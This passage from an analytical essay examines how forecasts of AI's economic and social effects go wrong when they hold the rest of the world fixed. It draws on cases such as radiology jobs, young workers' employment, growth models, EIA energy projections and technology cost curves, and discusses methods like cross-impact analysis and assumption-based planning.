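Frey and Osborne put physicians and surgeons, a group that includes radiologists, among the safest occupations, with a probability of automation below 1 percent. Three years later Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

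The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute (2025) counted 37,482 radiologists who in 2023 treated patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. It projected about 47,000 by 2055 even without more training places. Deena Mousa's *The algorithm will see you now* (2025) reports that American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training positions in 2025. Radiologists' average pay was $520,000, up 48 percent in ten years, so training places were not growing fast enough to meet demand.

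There are several explanations, and they have different implications for what happens next.

- **The technology was narrower than it looked.** A typical product detects one condition on one kind of scan, and many do worse at hospitals other than those that supplied the training images.
- **Radiologists do other work.** In a study of three hospitals they spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They also advise other doctors, talk to patients and supervise scans.
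- **Demand grew.** The population aged, and doctors ordered more scans.
- **Law and insurance favour a human reader.** Someone has to sign the report and take responsibility for a mistake, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses made by software alone.

The first is a technology error that better models can remove. The others are background conditions, and demand is the hardest to interpret. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists could read scans much faster. Imaging per insured American patient rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, and radiologists did not lose their jobs. Cheaper reading may have caused some of that growth, as cheaper production did in one version of the factory example. But few hospitals let AI read scans on its own, so AI can't yet have made reading much cheaper, and most of the recent demand for radiologists probably had other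 causes.

Hinton has since said that he was talking only about reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may be right about the direction. But new American doctors need about five years to become radiologists, so if hospitals had taken his advice in 2016, they would have had a worse shortage from about 2021.

### Young workers since 2022

Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has begun to fall for one group, workers aged 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew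 by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6 percent. Employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but those already in such jobs were no more likely than others to leave or lose them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them, and did not appear in the same way where they used it to help with their own work.

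Attributing this gap to AI assumes that the less exposed jobs show what would have happened to the exposed ones without AI. Other conditions can change under this assumption, but they must affect both groups equally. Several things changed at the same time that may not have affected both groups equally.

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that this is a more plausible cause of the gap than AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's past sensitivity to interest rates, the estimated decline only changed from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. The test is imperfect, because the sensitivities come from before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that make goods, but interest rates now look unlikely to explain most of the gap.

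Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimate to 9 points, and in another version of the sample it falls to 6 points and is no longer statistically significant. The pandemic may have disrupted the education of people who were about to enter graduate jobs. But AI is also good at the written knowledge that universities teach, so controlling for education may remove part of the effect of AI, and the two effects can't be separated with these data.

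The result depends only partly on the starting date. Exposed jobs did unusually well in the pandemic, gaining 13 points on the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, and then lost about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that loss only reversed the earlier gain, and that reversal was complete by November 2022. The decline since then took exposed jobs well below their 2018 and 2019 levels.

The comparison group may also have changed because of AI. If both groups would otherwise have stayed level, and less exposed jobs grew only because young people took them when they couldn't get exposed ones, the shortfall in exposed jobs would be 11 percent instead of 19. The payroll firm's customers are also not typical of the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed jobs fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in its data but by only 2.2 points in a large national survey.

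French data provide a partial check. The Banque de France reports in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. French employment law is very different from American law, which makes a purely American explanation less likely. But European interest rates also rose in 2022 and French students also lived through the pandemic, so the two countries are not independent tests.

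Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and make no forecast from them. AI probably caused some of the gap, since the gap is largest where AI does the work and among the youngest workers. Anyone who attributes all 19 percent to AI and projects the trend forward assumes that no other cause contributed to it or will in the future.

### Why forecasts of growth differ so much

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 1 percent to American productivity over ten years, while other economists have models in which the world economy grows by 30 percent a year. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) starts from the standard result that a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the saving multiplied by that part's share of the economy. The calculation has four steps.

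1. AI can affect tasks that account for about 19.9 percent of the economy.
2. Companies will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, a figure Acemoglu took from a study of computer vision. That leaves 4.6 percent of the economy (0.199 × 0.23).
3. In experiments with writers and customer service staff, AI cut labour costs by an average of 27 percent. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the total saving is about 14.4 percent.
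4. Multiplying the two gives 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66 percent over the whole decade.

Acemoglu then lowers this to 0.53 percent because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and AI will do worse on harder ones.

The result depends heavily on the second step. If companies automated every exposed task, the gain would be 2.9 percent. Aghion and Bunel (2024) put other published estimates into the same formula and got a middle figure of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's.

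Acemoglu leaves out new products, new kinds of work and any help AI gives to scientific research, arguing that these will matter little within ten years. Unusually, the calculation also holds AI itself nearly fixed, because the exposure figures and the experiments describe the language models of about 2023. The rule about multiplying shares is reliable only for small changes. If AI made a fifth of all tasks nearly free, people would spend their money differently and companies would reorganise, so the shares would change.

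Models of explosive growth start from a different question, which is what happens if machines can replace people in every task. In an ordinary growth model, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only about a third, because there is nobody to run the extra ones. If AI and robots can do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles output. The stock of machines then grows each year at the rate

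g = sA − δ

Here s is the share of output that people invest, A is the output from each dollar's worth of machines, and δ is the share of machines that wears out. Suppose s is 25 percent, A starts at one third, and δ is 5 percent.

| Output per dollar of machines (A) | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3.3% |
| 0.67 | 11.7% |
| 1.33 | 28.3% |

In this example, growth starts at an ordinary 3.3 percent even though machines have replaced workers. It becomes explosive because A rises. Some of the machines do research, the research makes all machines more productive, and the extra output pays for more research. Two doublings of A bring growth close to the 30 percent a year that Davidson (2021) used to define explosive growth.

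The simplest of these models leave out whatever might stop the loop, such as land, energy, regulation and experiments that take a fixed time. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) show how much one slow task can limit growth. If an economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions and AI makes 90 percent of them free, the remaining 10 percent still limits output to ten times its old level. But a tenfold rise over 20 years would be growth of 12 percent a year, so a bottleneck can prevent endless acceleration and still allow a huge change.

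Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments and concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks. Some newer models, such as Epoch AI's GATE, let investment respond to what AI can do.

Acemoglu's result and the explosive one don't directly contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions about the technology. Acemoglu's is the better forecast for someone who expects AI to stay near its 2023 level for ten years. That expectation already looks wrong, so his figure is probably too low. How much too low depends on how quickly companies put better AI to use.

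### How fast can institutions change?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think companies will be slow to adopt AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates four steps: inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to try the products, and reorganising work around them. AI companies control only the first step and part of the second. The rest depends on training, contracts, safety rules and habits, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades, as they did when factories adopted electric motors. Prospect contrasts their essay with the predictions of Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts assume much faster change.

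Narayanan and Kapoor assume the rest of the world changes, but at roughly its historical speed. Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), objected that AI can help with its own adoption. A capable AI could rewrite a company's software, train the staff and draft the safety case for a regulator, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself. Workers have also adopted AI quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers use it, though Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of these people use it for only a small part of their working hours.

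How much AI can speed up adoption depends on how much of the time goes to steps it can shorten. Suppose a hospital needs ten years to reorganise around a new tool, six for technical work and four for clinical trials and negotiations. If AI makes the technical work ten times as fast, the total falls to 4.6 years. Even if the technical work took no time, the trials and negotiations would still take four years. A forecast based on the historical ten years would therefore be badly wrong, as would a forecast of a few months.

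In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan moved somewhat closer to their critics. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. One reason they give is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Most of the work of changing an institution is open-ended, so this gap supports their argument for now, but it is a feature of current AI and could narrow.

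They also want governments to reform institutions so that society can cope better. That makes the speed of institutions partly a choice. If governments followed this advice, forecasts that assume slow institutions would become less accurate.

### Harm and defence

Forecasts of harm from AI involve at least two things that change: what attackers can do and how well others can stop them. Suppose criminals send a company 1,000 fraudulent messages a month and its filters stop 90 percent, so 100 get through.

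| What changes | Messages sent | Share stopped | Messages that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
| AI helps only the criminals | 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 |
| AI helps only the filters | 1,000 | 99% | 10 |
| AI helps both | 10,000 | 99% | 100 |

Holding the filters fixed makes the forecast ten times too high, and holding the criminals fixed makes it ten times too low. In the last row, the two improvements cancel out only because they are the same size, which they may not be.

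In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage and colleagues said openly that they were holding defences fixed. They described attacks that were likely to appear soon if people did not develop adequate defences, and left open which side would gain in the long run. A conditional forecast like this is useful for deciding which defences to build, but a reader who ignores the condition will expect too much harm, at least where the warning leads someone to act. Anthropic tried to prevent the condition from holding when it gave Mythos Preview first to a limited group of organisations, so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

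Bill Gates made the opposite mistake in January 2004, when he predicted that spam would be solved within two years. Microsoft was developing ways to verify senders and make bulk email expensive. But spammers changed their methods, for example by sending from other people's infected computers, and spam was still a large share of all email in 2006. Filters eventually kept most of it out of people's inboxes, so Gates was less wrong about what users would see than about how much spam there would be.

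In a 2025 study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute varied both AI capability and the defences against it. It asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 superforecasters, for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. Adding strict safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders removed most of that increase, bringing the forecast down to 0.4 percent.

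They were less accurate about the timing. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a test around the time of the survey suggested that OpenAI's o3 model already had. The safeguards require legislation and agreement among companies that make DNA, which usually take years. The 0.4 percent estimate also depends on developers keeping the most capable models under their own control, since anyone who can download a model can remove its safeguards.

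## When is it reasonable to hold the rest fixed?

Some of these forecasters held the background fixed on purpose. Brundage and colleagues left defences against malicious AI unchanged so that readers could see which new ones were worth building. There are good reasons to do this, though most apply only to certain kinds of forecast.

### Studying one change at a time

Economists often reason "other things equal", working out the effect of one cause while assuming the others don't change. Alfred Marshall, whose *Principles of Economics* made the method standard, compared it to shutting inconvenient causes in a pound, like stray animals. Which causes he set aside depended on the period. If a cattle plague makes people buy more fish for a year or two, an economist can treat the fishing fleet as roughly fixed. Over a generation, people can build boats and train crews, so the economist has to let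 the fleet vary. Marshall admitted that narrowing a question made the answer more exact but less like real life, and recommended bringing the other causes back in step by step.

For small changes, the method amounts to keeping the first term of this sum and dropping the second:

change in outcome ≈ a × ΔT + b × ΔB

ΔT and ΔB are the changes in the technology and the background, and a and b are their effects on the outcome per unit of change. Dropping bΔB causes little error if the background barely changes, if it hardly affects the outcome, or if aΔT is much larger. But the technology's effect per unit, a, also has to stay the same when the background changes. In the factory example it didn't, because the machine's effect on jobs depended on demand.

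Energy researchers routinely hold other factors fixed. *Implications of uncertainty in technology cost projections for least-cost decarbonized electricity systems* describes a model simple enough to run thousands of times. The researchers changed only the cost estimates and kept hourly demand, the discount rate, and the wind and sunshine the same, so any difference between runs came from costs. They warned against designing a power system directly from the results.

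In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson applied the method to a much larger change. He supposed that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them as software, producing "ems" that employers can copy. According to MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he considers this a good guess for the next transition as disruptive as farming or industry. He took standard results from economics and other fields as given and worked out what they implied for a society of ems. He mostly assumed light regulation, because competitive markets are easier to analyse.

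His defence is that a detailed baseline can be useful even if it never comes true. In the book he put the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand. But he expected the analysis to be useful for at least 30 percent of future situations if his main assumptions held, and for at least 10 percent overall.

Anyone who disagrees with an assumption can change it and see which conclusions still hold, as the economist Bryan Caplan did for five pages of Hanson's book in *Hanson's Predictions*. Hanson thought that clans of copied ems might discourage open disagreement so that their members would still feel like the same person. In Caplan's scenario ems have little scope to disagree or organise themselves, so clans would have little reason to discourage disagreement. Hanson's prediction therefore depended on who controls the ems as well as on the technology. Caplan also thought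 Hanson should have held more fixed. Hanson expects our descendants' habits to differ from ours as much as ours differ from our ancestors'. Caplan replied in Econlib (2016) that Shakespeare's characters are at least as believable as those in modern fiction.

A bigger problem for the book is that its scenario requires ems to arrive before other AI of human ability. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their field had come toward that level in 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way, so at a constant pace the whole distance would take two to four centuries. AI has since advanced far faster than brain scanning, so the world that Hanson added ems to will probably not exist by the time anyone can make one.

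### What if no law changed?

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, projects American energy use decades ahead in its *Annual Energy Outlook*. The main projection assumes that current laws stay in force and that tax credits expire on schedule. The *Annual Energy Outlook 2025* concedes that some readers may find this unsatisfying, since policy rarely stays the same for long. But without a fixed baseline, nobody could tell what a new law would change.

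EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) projects that battery-electric vehicles will make up 40 to 46 percent of cars and light trucks on the road in 2050 if recent emission standards remain in place, and about 18 percent if they are removed. The estimated effect of the standards is therefore 22 to 28 percentage points. That estimate could be right even if neither projection comes true, as long as the model's other errors affect both projections about equally.

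A change of law in 2009 made it unusually easy to measure the error that comes from holding policy fixed. In December 2008 the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) projected that the United States would have 44 gigawatts of wind power by 2014. Two months later Congress extended the tax credits for wind, and in April the agency reran the projection with the new law and got 66 gigawatts. The actual figure was 66 (EIA 2016), so almost all of the first projection's 22-gigawatt error came from holding the law fixed.

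That example isn't typical, and the agency chose it to answer its critics. In *Looking the wrong way*, Gilbert and Sovacool (2016) examined twelve years of projections, found them consistently too low for most renewables, and blamed faults in the model itself. The agency also admits that it did not foresee how sharply the price of solar power would fall. The figures below come from EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), which compares old projections with what happened.

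| Quantity | Average error | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63% |
| Total energy use | 9.2% | 81% |
| Energy used per dollar of output | 11.7% | 96% |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16% |
| Solar generation | 46.2% | 20% |
| Coal generation | 48.8% | 98% |

Assuming that laws stay fixed would produce errors in these directions, because Congress kept extending the credits for wind and solar, and new rules usually made energy use more efficient. But other changes contributed to the same errors. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) also attributes low energy use to the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, and much of coal's decline to cheap shale gas. In some years gas production exceeded even the agency's special projection for plentiful supply.

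The agency has long warned that its main case is not a prediction. In *EIA’s Annual Energy Outlook scenario development process*, Namovicz (2022) told electricity planners that it was a benchmark and not necessarily the most likely outcome. Yet policymakers and Wall Street analysts generally treat it as the agency's best guess, according to Inside Climate News' *Clean Energy Potential Gets Short Shrift in Policymaking, Group Says*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Energy Outlook (AEO)* notes that there are few other projections for the United States, which may be one reason. It also notes that companies use the agency's projection to justify investments.

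Inside Climate News' *America's Energy Future* reports that Texas regulators cited one of the agency's projections of low gas prices when they rejected what would have been the country's largest wind farm. They may have been right about the price, since gas has generally turned out cheaper than the agency projected. The agency's January 2019 outlook projected that coal's share of electricity would fall from 28 percent in 2018 to 17 percent in 2050, but it was already 16 percent by 2025. An investor who bought a coal plant based on that projection would have expected the decline to take about 25 years longer than it did.

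Politicians can misread the baseline too. In the Department of Energy's *DOE Statement on EIA Annual Energy Outlook*, a spokesperson said that the 2025 outlook reflected the previous administration's "disastrous path". The projection included that administration's rules only because they were in force on the cutoff date. In 2026 the EIA renamed its main case the "Counterfactual Baseline" and described its assumptions as an "experimental control". The new name should make the mistake less likely, though people who need a number for 2050 will probably keep using the baseline.

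### Short forecasts

Less can change in three years than in thirty. Suppose again that an outcome needs five independent conditions, each with a 90 percent chance of lasting a decade. The chance that all five last is 85 percent over three years (0.9^1.5) and 21 percent over thirty (0.9^15).

In the EIA's record, a shorter horizon helps some forecasts much more than others. The spread of errors for total energy use was 3.5 percent three years into a projection and 8 percent after ten. For coal use, it rose from 13 to 41 percent over the same period. Oil prices were typically off by a factor of about 1.6 after three years, so a short forecast that depends on the oil price can be worse than a long one that doesn't.

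Total energy use changes slowly because people keep expensive equipment for a long time. In most of the agency's 2026 projections, electric vehicles reach half of new sales by 2032 but still make up less than half of the vehicles on the road in 2050. A forecaster can safely hold a stock of equipment like this fixed for three years, but prices, laws and investors' moods can change in a month.

A three-year AI forecast may therefore need less background than a thirty-year one, but AI that speeds up research could also speed up parts of the background. If all five conditions in the example changed five times as fast, three years would bring fifteen years' worth of change, and the chance that they all last would fall from 85 to 45 percent. In practice, only some conditions would change faster, and election dates, for example, would stay the same.

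### When one cause outweighs the rest

Solar cells cost about $1,910 per watt of output in full sunlight in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and 82 cents in 2013. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) compare this roughly 2,330-fold fall with the price of coal, which has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years. They call even the drop in gas prices caused by fracking tiny by comparison. Someone forecasting whether solar power would ever compete with fossil fuels could therefore have ignored most changes in fuel prices.

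The date is more sensitive. Solar modules have been getting about 10 percent cheaper a year, so they need about 11 years (ln 3 / 0.10) to catch up with a rival that costs a third as much and stays at that price. If the rival's price also fell to a third of its starting level, they would need 22 years. Transistors, which got about 40 percent cheaper a year, would have closed the first gap in 2.2 years. The background therefore matters less to the timing of a fast-improving technology, which is a good reason to ignore much of it when forecasting what AI will cost.

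It is hard to justify ignoring the rest of the world when forecasting a technology's adoption or effects. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expected policy to remain a dominant influence on how much wind and solar power Americans would build, even after solar prices fell. In its 2026 outlook, the EIA adds that changes in population and economic growth can "easily swamp" large changes in energy technology.

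### Trends that already contain other changes

Some trends have continued through wars, recessions and new laws, so a forecaster who extends them allows for such events without modelling them. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested this on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They compared six formulas, of which two matter most here:

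- **Moore's law, in a general form:** cost = C × e^(−rt), so cost falls by the same percentage every year.
- **Wright's law, or the experience curve:** cost = K × x^(−w), where x is the number of units ever made, so cost falls by the same percentage every time x doubles.

For each year in the data, Nagy and colleagues fitted the formulas to what people knew then and forecast the years that followed. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. In a 2017 follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues also found only a slight advantage for experience curves.

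The uncertainty was still large. Using solar data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 such forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. They treated cost as a random walk with a trend, in which every year's shock permanently shifts the starting point for the next. The average squared error should then grow roughly in proportion to

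τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first part comes from new shocks and the second from getting the trend slightly wrong. With m = 16, a typical error 20 years ahead is about 3.6 times as large as one three years ahead. Actual errors grew at about this rate, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for shocks that carry over into the following year. Trends did sometimes break, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. More than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

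Farmer and Lafond's study is the best evidence for extrapolating a single technology's trend, and its findings may also help explain why the computing forecasts of 1967 did so well. But Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power and crude oil. They used the whole record to decide which to drop, which a forecaster in 1970 could not have done. For decades, experts kept underestimating the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three.

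Costs also seem to follow trends better than adoption does. Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar energy kept growing as it had, it could supply 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027. They warned, however, that production was more likely to depart from its trend. In 2024 solar supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity and a smaller share of its total energy.

A trend can also depend on a background condition that has not yet changed. Moore's and Wright's laws gave similar forecasts because production of nearly every technology in the data was growing exponentially. Suppose the total number of units ever made grows at 30 percent a year and cost falls at 10 percent, so the exponent w in Wright's law is one third. If yearly production then stops growing, the total quadruples in ten years (1 + 10 × 0.3). Under Wright's law, cost will fall by 37 percent over that time (1 − 4^(−1/3)),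 and under Moore's law by 63 percent (1 − e^(−1)). A forecaster could hardly have used the past data to choose between the two laws. Trends in AI that depend on fast-growing investment have the same weakness.

Even so, extrapolating from past trends may be better than the usual alternative of asking experts. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 study in which Meng and colleagues found that models based on experience curves had forecast energy costs better than experts had. They also found that both methods had underestimated progress for almost every technology, probably because policies and markets had changed across the whole energy sector. The past trends already reflected some of these changes, and the rest made the forecasts too pessimistic.

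A forecaster also has to choose the form of the learning curve. *The structure of technological learning* shows that, for hydrogen-making equipment, equally defensible forms give materially different costs even with the same rate of learning. In one form, for instance, every country learns from all the others' factories.

### Extra detail can make a forecast worse

Letting the background vary means adding assumptions, and each can be wrong. Nagy and colleagues tested a formula that combined Moore's and Wright's laws. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Another formula added yearly production to Wright's law, and its long-range forecasts were worse than those of Wright's law alone. With only a few decades of data, the extra terms had partly fitted chance variation.

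In an essay on the Hudson Institute website, Herman Kahn called straightforward extrapolation and historical examples the two most important ways of studying the future. He claimed that journalists who extended trends had often predicted better than very skilled scientists and engineers. Kahn reasoned that an expert who knew how to make the next improvement would already be making it, so experts tend to doubt improvements they can't yet explain. He didn't count how often the journalists did better, but Mullins's finding that trends beat expert opinion supports this claim.

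Kahn acknowledged that growth curves eventually flatten and that a forecaster has to study the causes to judge when. The choice of starting period can also matter more than the method. If a country's economy has grown by 2 percent a year for a long time but by 6 percent a year for the past decade, extending the first rate for 30 years makes the economy 1.8 times as large, and extending the second makes it 5.7 times as large. To choose between them, a forecaster has to know why growth sped up, and that knowledge is mostly about the background. Kahn and Wiener had themselves wrongly expected the fast growth of the post-war years to last.

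American energy use is a good case for simply assuming no change. It has stayed between 88 and 99 quadrillion British thermal units for about 30 years, so a forecast that froze it at any year's level in that period would never have been wrong by more than 12.5 percent. The EIA's detailed model was wrong by 9.2 percent on average. But the total stayed level because two large changes cancelled out. Between 2000 and 2025, the economy grew by about 72 percent and the energy used per dollar of output fell by about 43 percent. A forecast that froze only one of the two would have been badly wrong.

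### When the assumption does little harm

A forecaster can reasonably hold the rest fixed if at least one of these conditions is met:

- The forecast compares two choices, the background would affect both about equally, and readers will use only the difference.
- The conditions that matter take much longer to change than the period of the forecast, and the technology won't speed them up.
- The largest plausible change in the background would move the result by less than the reader's decision can tolerate.
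- The trend has already survived changes like those ahead, and whatever has been driving it can keep growing.

A forecast of solar module prices three years ahead probably meets the last three conditions, but a forecast of employment 30 years after AI can do most jobs meets none of them.

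## How can a forecast take change elsewhere into account?

Anyone forecasting employment 30 years after AI can do most jobs needs a way to account for other changes in the world. Forecasters have developed several procedures for this since the 1960s. Most take a lot of work, and researchers have tested very few against what later happened.

### Cross-impact analysis

In a typical Delphi survey, as described in *Long Range Forecasting Methodology* (Dalkey, 1967), experts estimate a date or a probability for each development separately. But the estimate for one development often depends on what happens with another, and separate estimates can't show this. For example, if breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they use, became safe and common, governments would have less reason to hurry the development of fusion power.

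Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised cross-impact analysis in 1966 to record how events change one another's probabilities. They first used it in a game that Kaiser Aluminum gave away for its 100th anniversary. Each card described a future event, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see the new probabilities of other events. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes the version that analysts later ran on computers.

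1. Choose the events, usually between 10 and 40.
2. Estimate the probability of each one.
3. For each pair, estimate how likely one event would be if the other happened.
4. Check that the estimates don't contradict one another.
5. Have a computer take the events in random order, decide each by chance and adjust the odds of the rest. Repeat this many times and count how often each event happens.
6. Change one estimate and run it again to see what else moves.

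In the last step of Gordon's example about the chemical industry, assuming that governments were certain to intervene more in innovation raised the probability of declining returns on research from 20 to 29 percent.

The fourth step can correct a forecast without a computer. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 0.40 probability that AI will automate most remote work by 2035, and a 0.30 probability that power supply will be severely limited. If power is limited, the forecaster puts the probability of automation at only 0.20. The total has to be the average over both cases, weighted by their probabilities:

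P(automation) = P(limit) × P(automation if limit) + P(no limit) × P(automation if no limit)

0.40 = 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × P(automation if no limit)

The missing probability is therefore 0.34 / 0.70, or about 0.49. A forecaster who took ample power for granted would put the probability of automation at 49 percent, about 9 percentage points too high. The 49 percent is correct as a conditional forecast, but it leaves out the futures in which power is short.

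The overstatement equals the probability of the limit multiplied by the difference the limit makes, here 0.30 × (0.49 − 0.20). If the limit had the same effect but only a 10 percent probability, ignoring it would add about 3 points to the forecast. The check also exposes contradictions. An expert who said 0.20 with the limit and 0.45 without it would imply a total of 0.375, and would have to change at least one of the numbers. Gordon considered learning from such corrections one of the method's main benefits.

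Estimating the effect in the other direction is harder than it looks. In the example, the probability that power is limited and automation happens anyway is 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.06. So if we learned that automation had happened, the probability of a power limit would fall from 0.30 to 0.15 (0.06 / 0.40). But an expert might reasonably say that automation makes a power shortage more likely, because data centres use so much electricity. The expert would be describing automation's effect on the power supply, whereas 0.15 is the probability of a power limit that we would infer from learning that automation had happened.

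One of Gordon's examples has this problem. Event 1 has a probability of 0.25 and event 2 a probability of 0.40. If event 1 happens, the probability of event 2 rises to 0.50, and if event 2 happens, the probability of event 1 rises to 0.60. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.50 gives a 0.125 probability that both happen, but multiplying 0.40 by 0.60 gives 0.24. Both conditional estimates pass Gordon's consistency check because the check tests each direction separately. The numbers can be reconciled if each conditional estimate assumes that the other event happens first, but then the experts also need to consider the order of events.

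Cross-impact analysis is tedious, because ten events require 90 conditional estimates and 40 events require 1,560. Gordon warned that people may well lose attention before they finish. The method normally covers only pairs of events, and it leaves out any influence that nobody lists. Some versions replace probabilities with looser scores. In *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022) consider this a problem for anyone who needs an estimate that doesn't understate a risk. The method can improve accuracy only if people judge conditional probabilities better than ordinary ones, which Gordon called unproved.

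### Assumption-based planning

Cross-impact analysis works only if someone lists the right events. Assumption-based planning starts from an existing plan and looks for the assumptions behind it, which makes sense if Ascher was right that core assumptions matter more than methods. RAND, an American research organisation, developed it for the US Army, whose planners had been extending current trends as far as 30 years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) thought extending trends had been reasonable during the Cold War but not after the Soviet Union collapsed, and they proposed a five-step method in *Assumption-Based Planning*.

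1. Find the assumptions that would force a significant change of plan if they were false.
2. Work out which of them could fail within the planning period, and what could make them fail.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less secure.
4. Choose shaping actions, which help an assumption hold or help it fail.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for a failure.

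Someone could apply the first three steps to the forecast that AI will automate most remote work by 2035. The signposts below are invented.

| Assumption | Signpost | Move the forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Investment keeps growing | The largest AI companies cut planned spending on data centres two quarters in a row | Later |
| Power supply keeps up | New data centres in the main regions wait more than five years for a grid connection | Later |
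| Governments allow it | A large economy requires a person to approve AI's work in several office professions | Later |
| AI speeds up research only moderately | Outside auditors find progress running at four times its old pace | Earlier |

A government that relies on income taxes could then influence the outcome by changing the rules on AI adoption, or hedge by designing a tax that doesn't depend on wages.

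The first step alone can catch a serious mistake, such as the AI Futures Project's confusion over whether its dates allowed for government intervention. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making.

Finding these assumptions takes time, because organisations rarely write them all down and analysts have to look for them in documents and interviews. There is no evidence that the method makes forecasts more accurate. Dewar and colleagues argued that no short-term test could prove that a planning method works, and that following one plan for years wouldn't prove it either without a rival plan to compare. They counted the method a success because Army planners had used it, which shows that the planners found it useful but not that they foresaw events any better. In his 2002 book on the method, Dewar says its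 purpose is to confront uncertainty honestly, whatever a plan's chance of success.

### Conditional questions and trees

An organisation can't watch every signpost, so it has to know which ones would change its forecast most. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to identify such signposts by bringing together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds most.

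McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, turned this into a procedure. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events at least 10 percent likely that would change the estimate significantly. Events could branch into further events, forming a tree. The researchers wrote 75 precise questions based on the interviews. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

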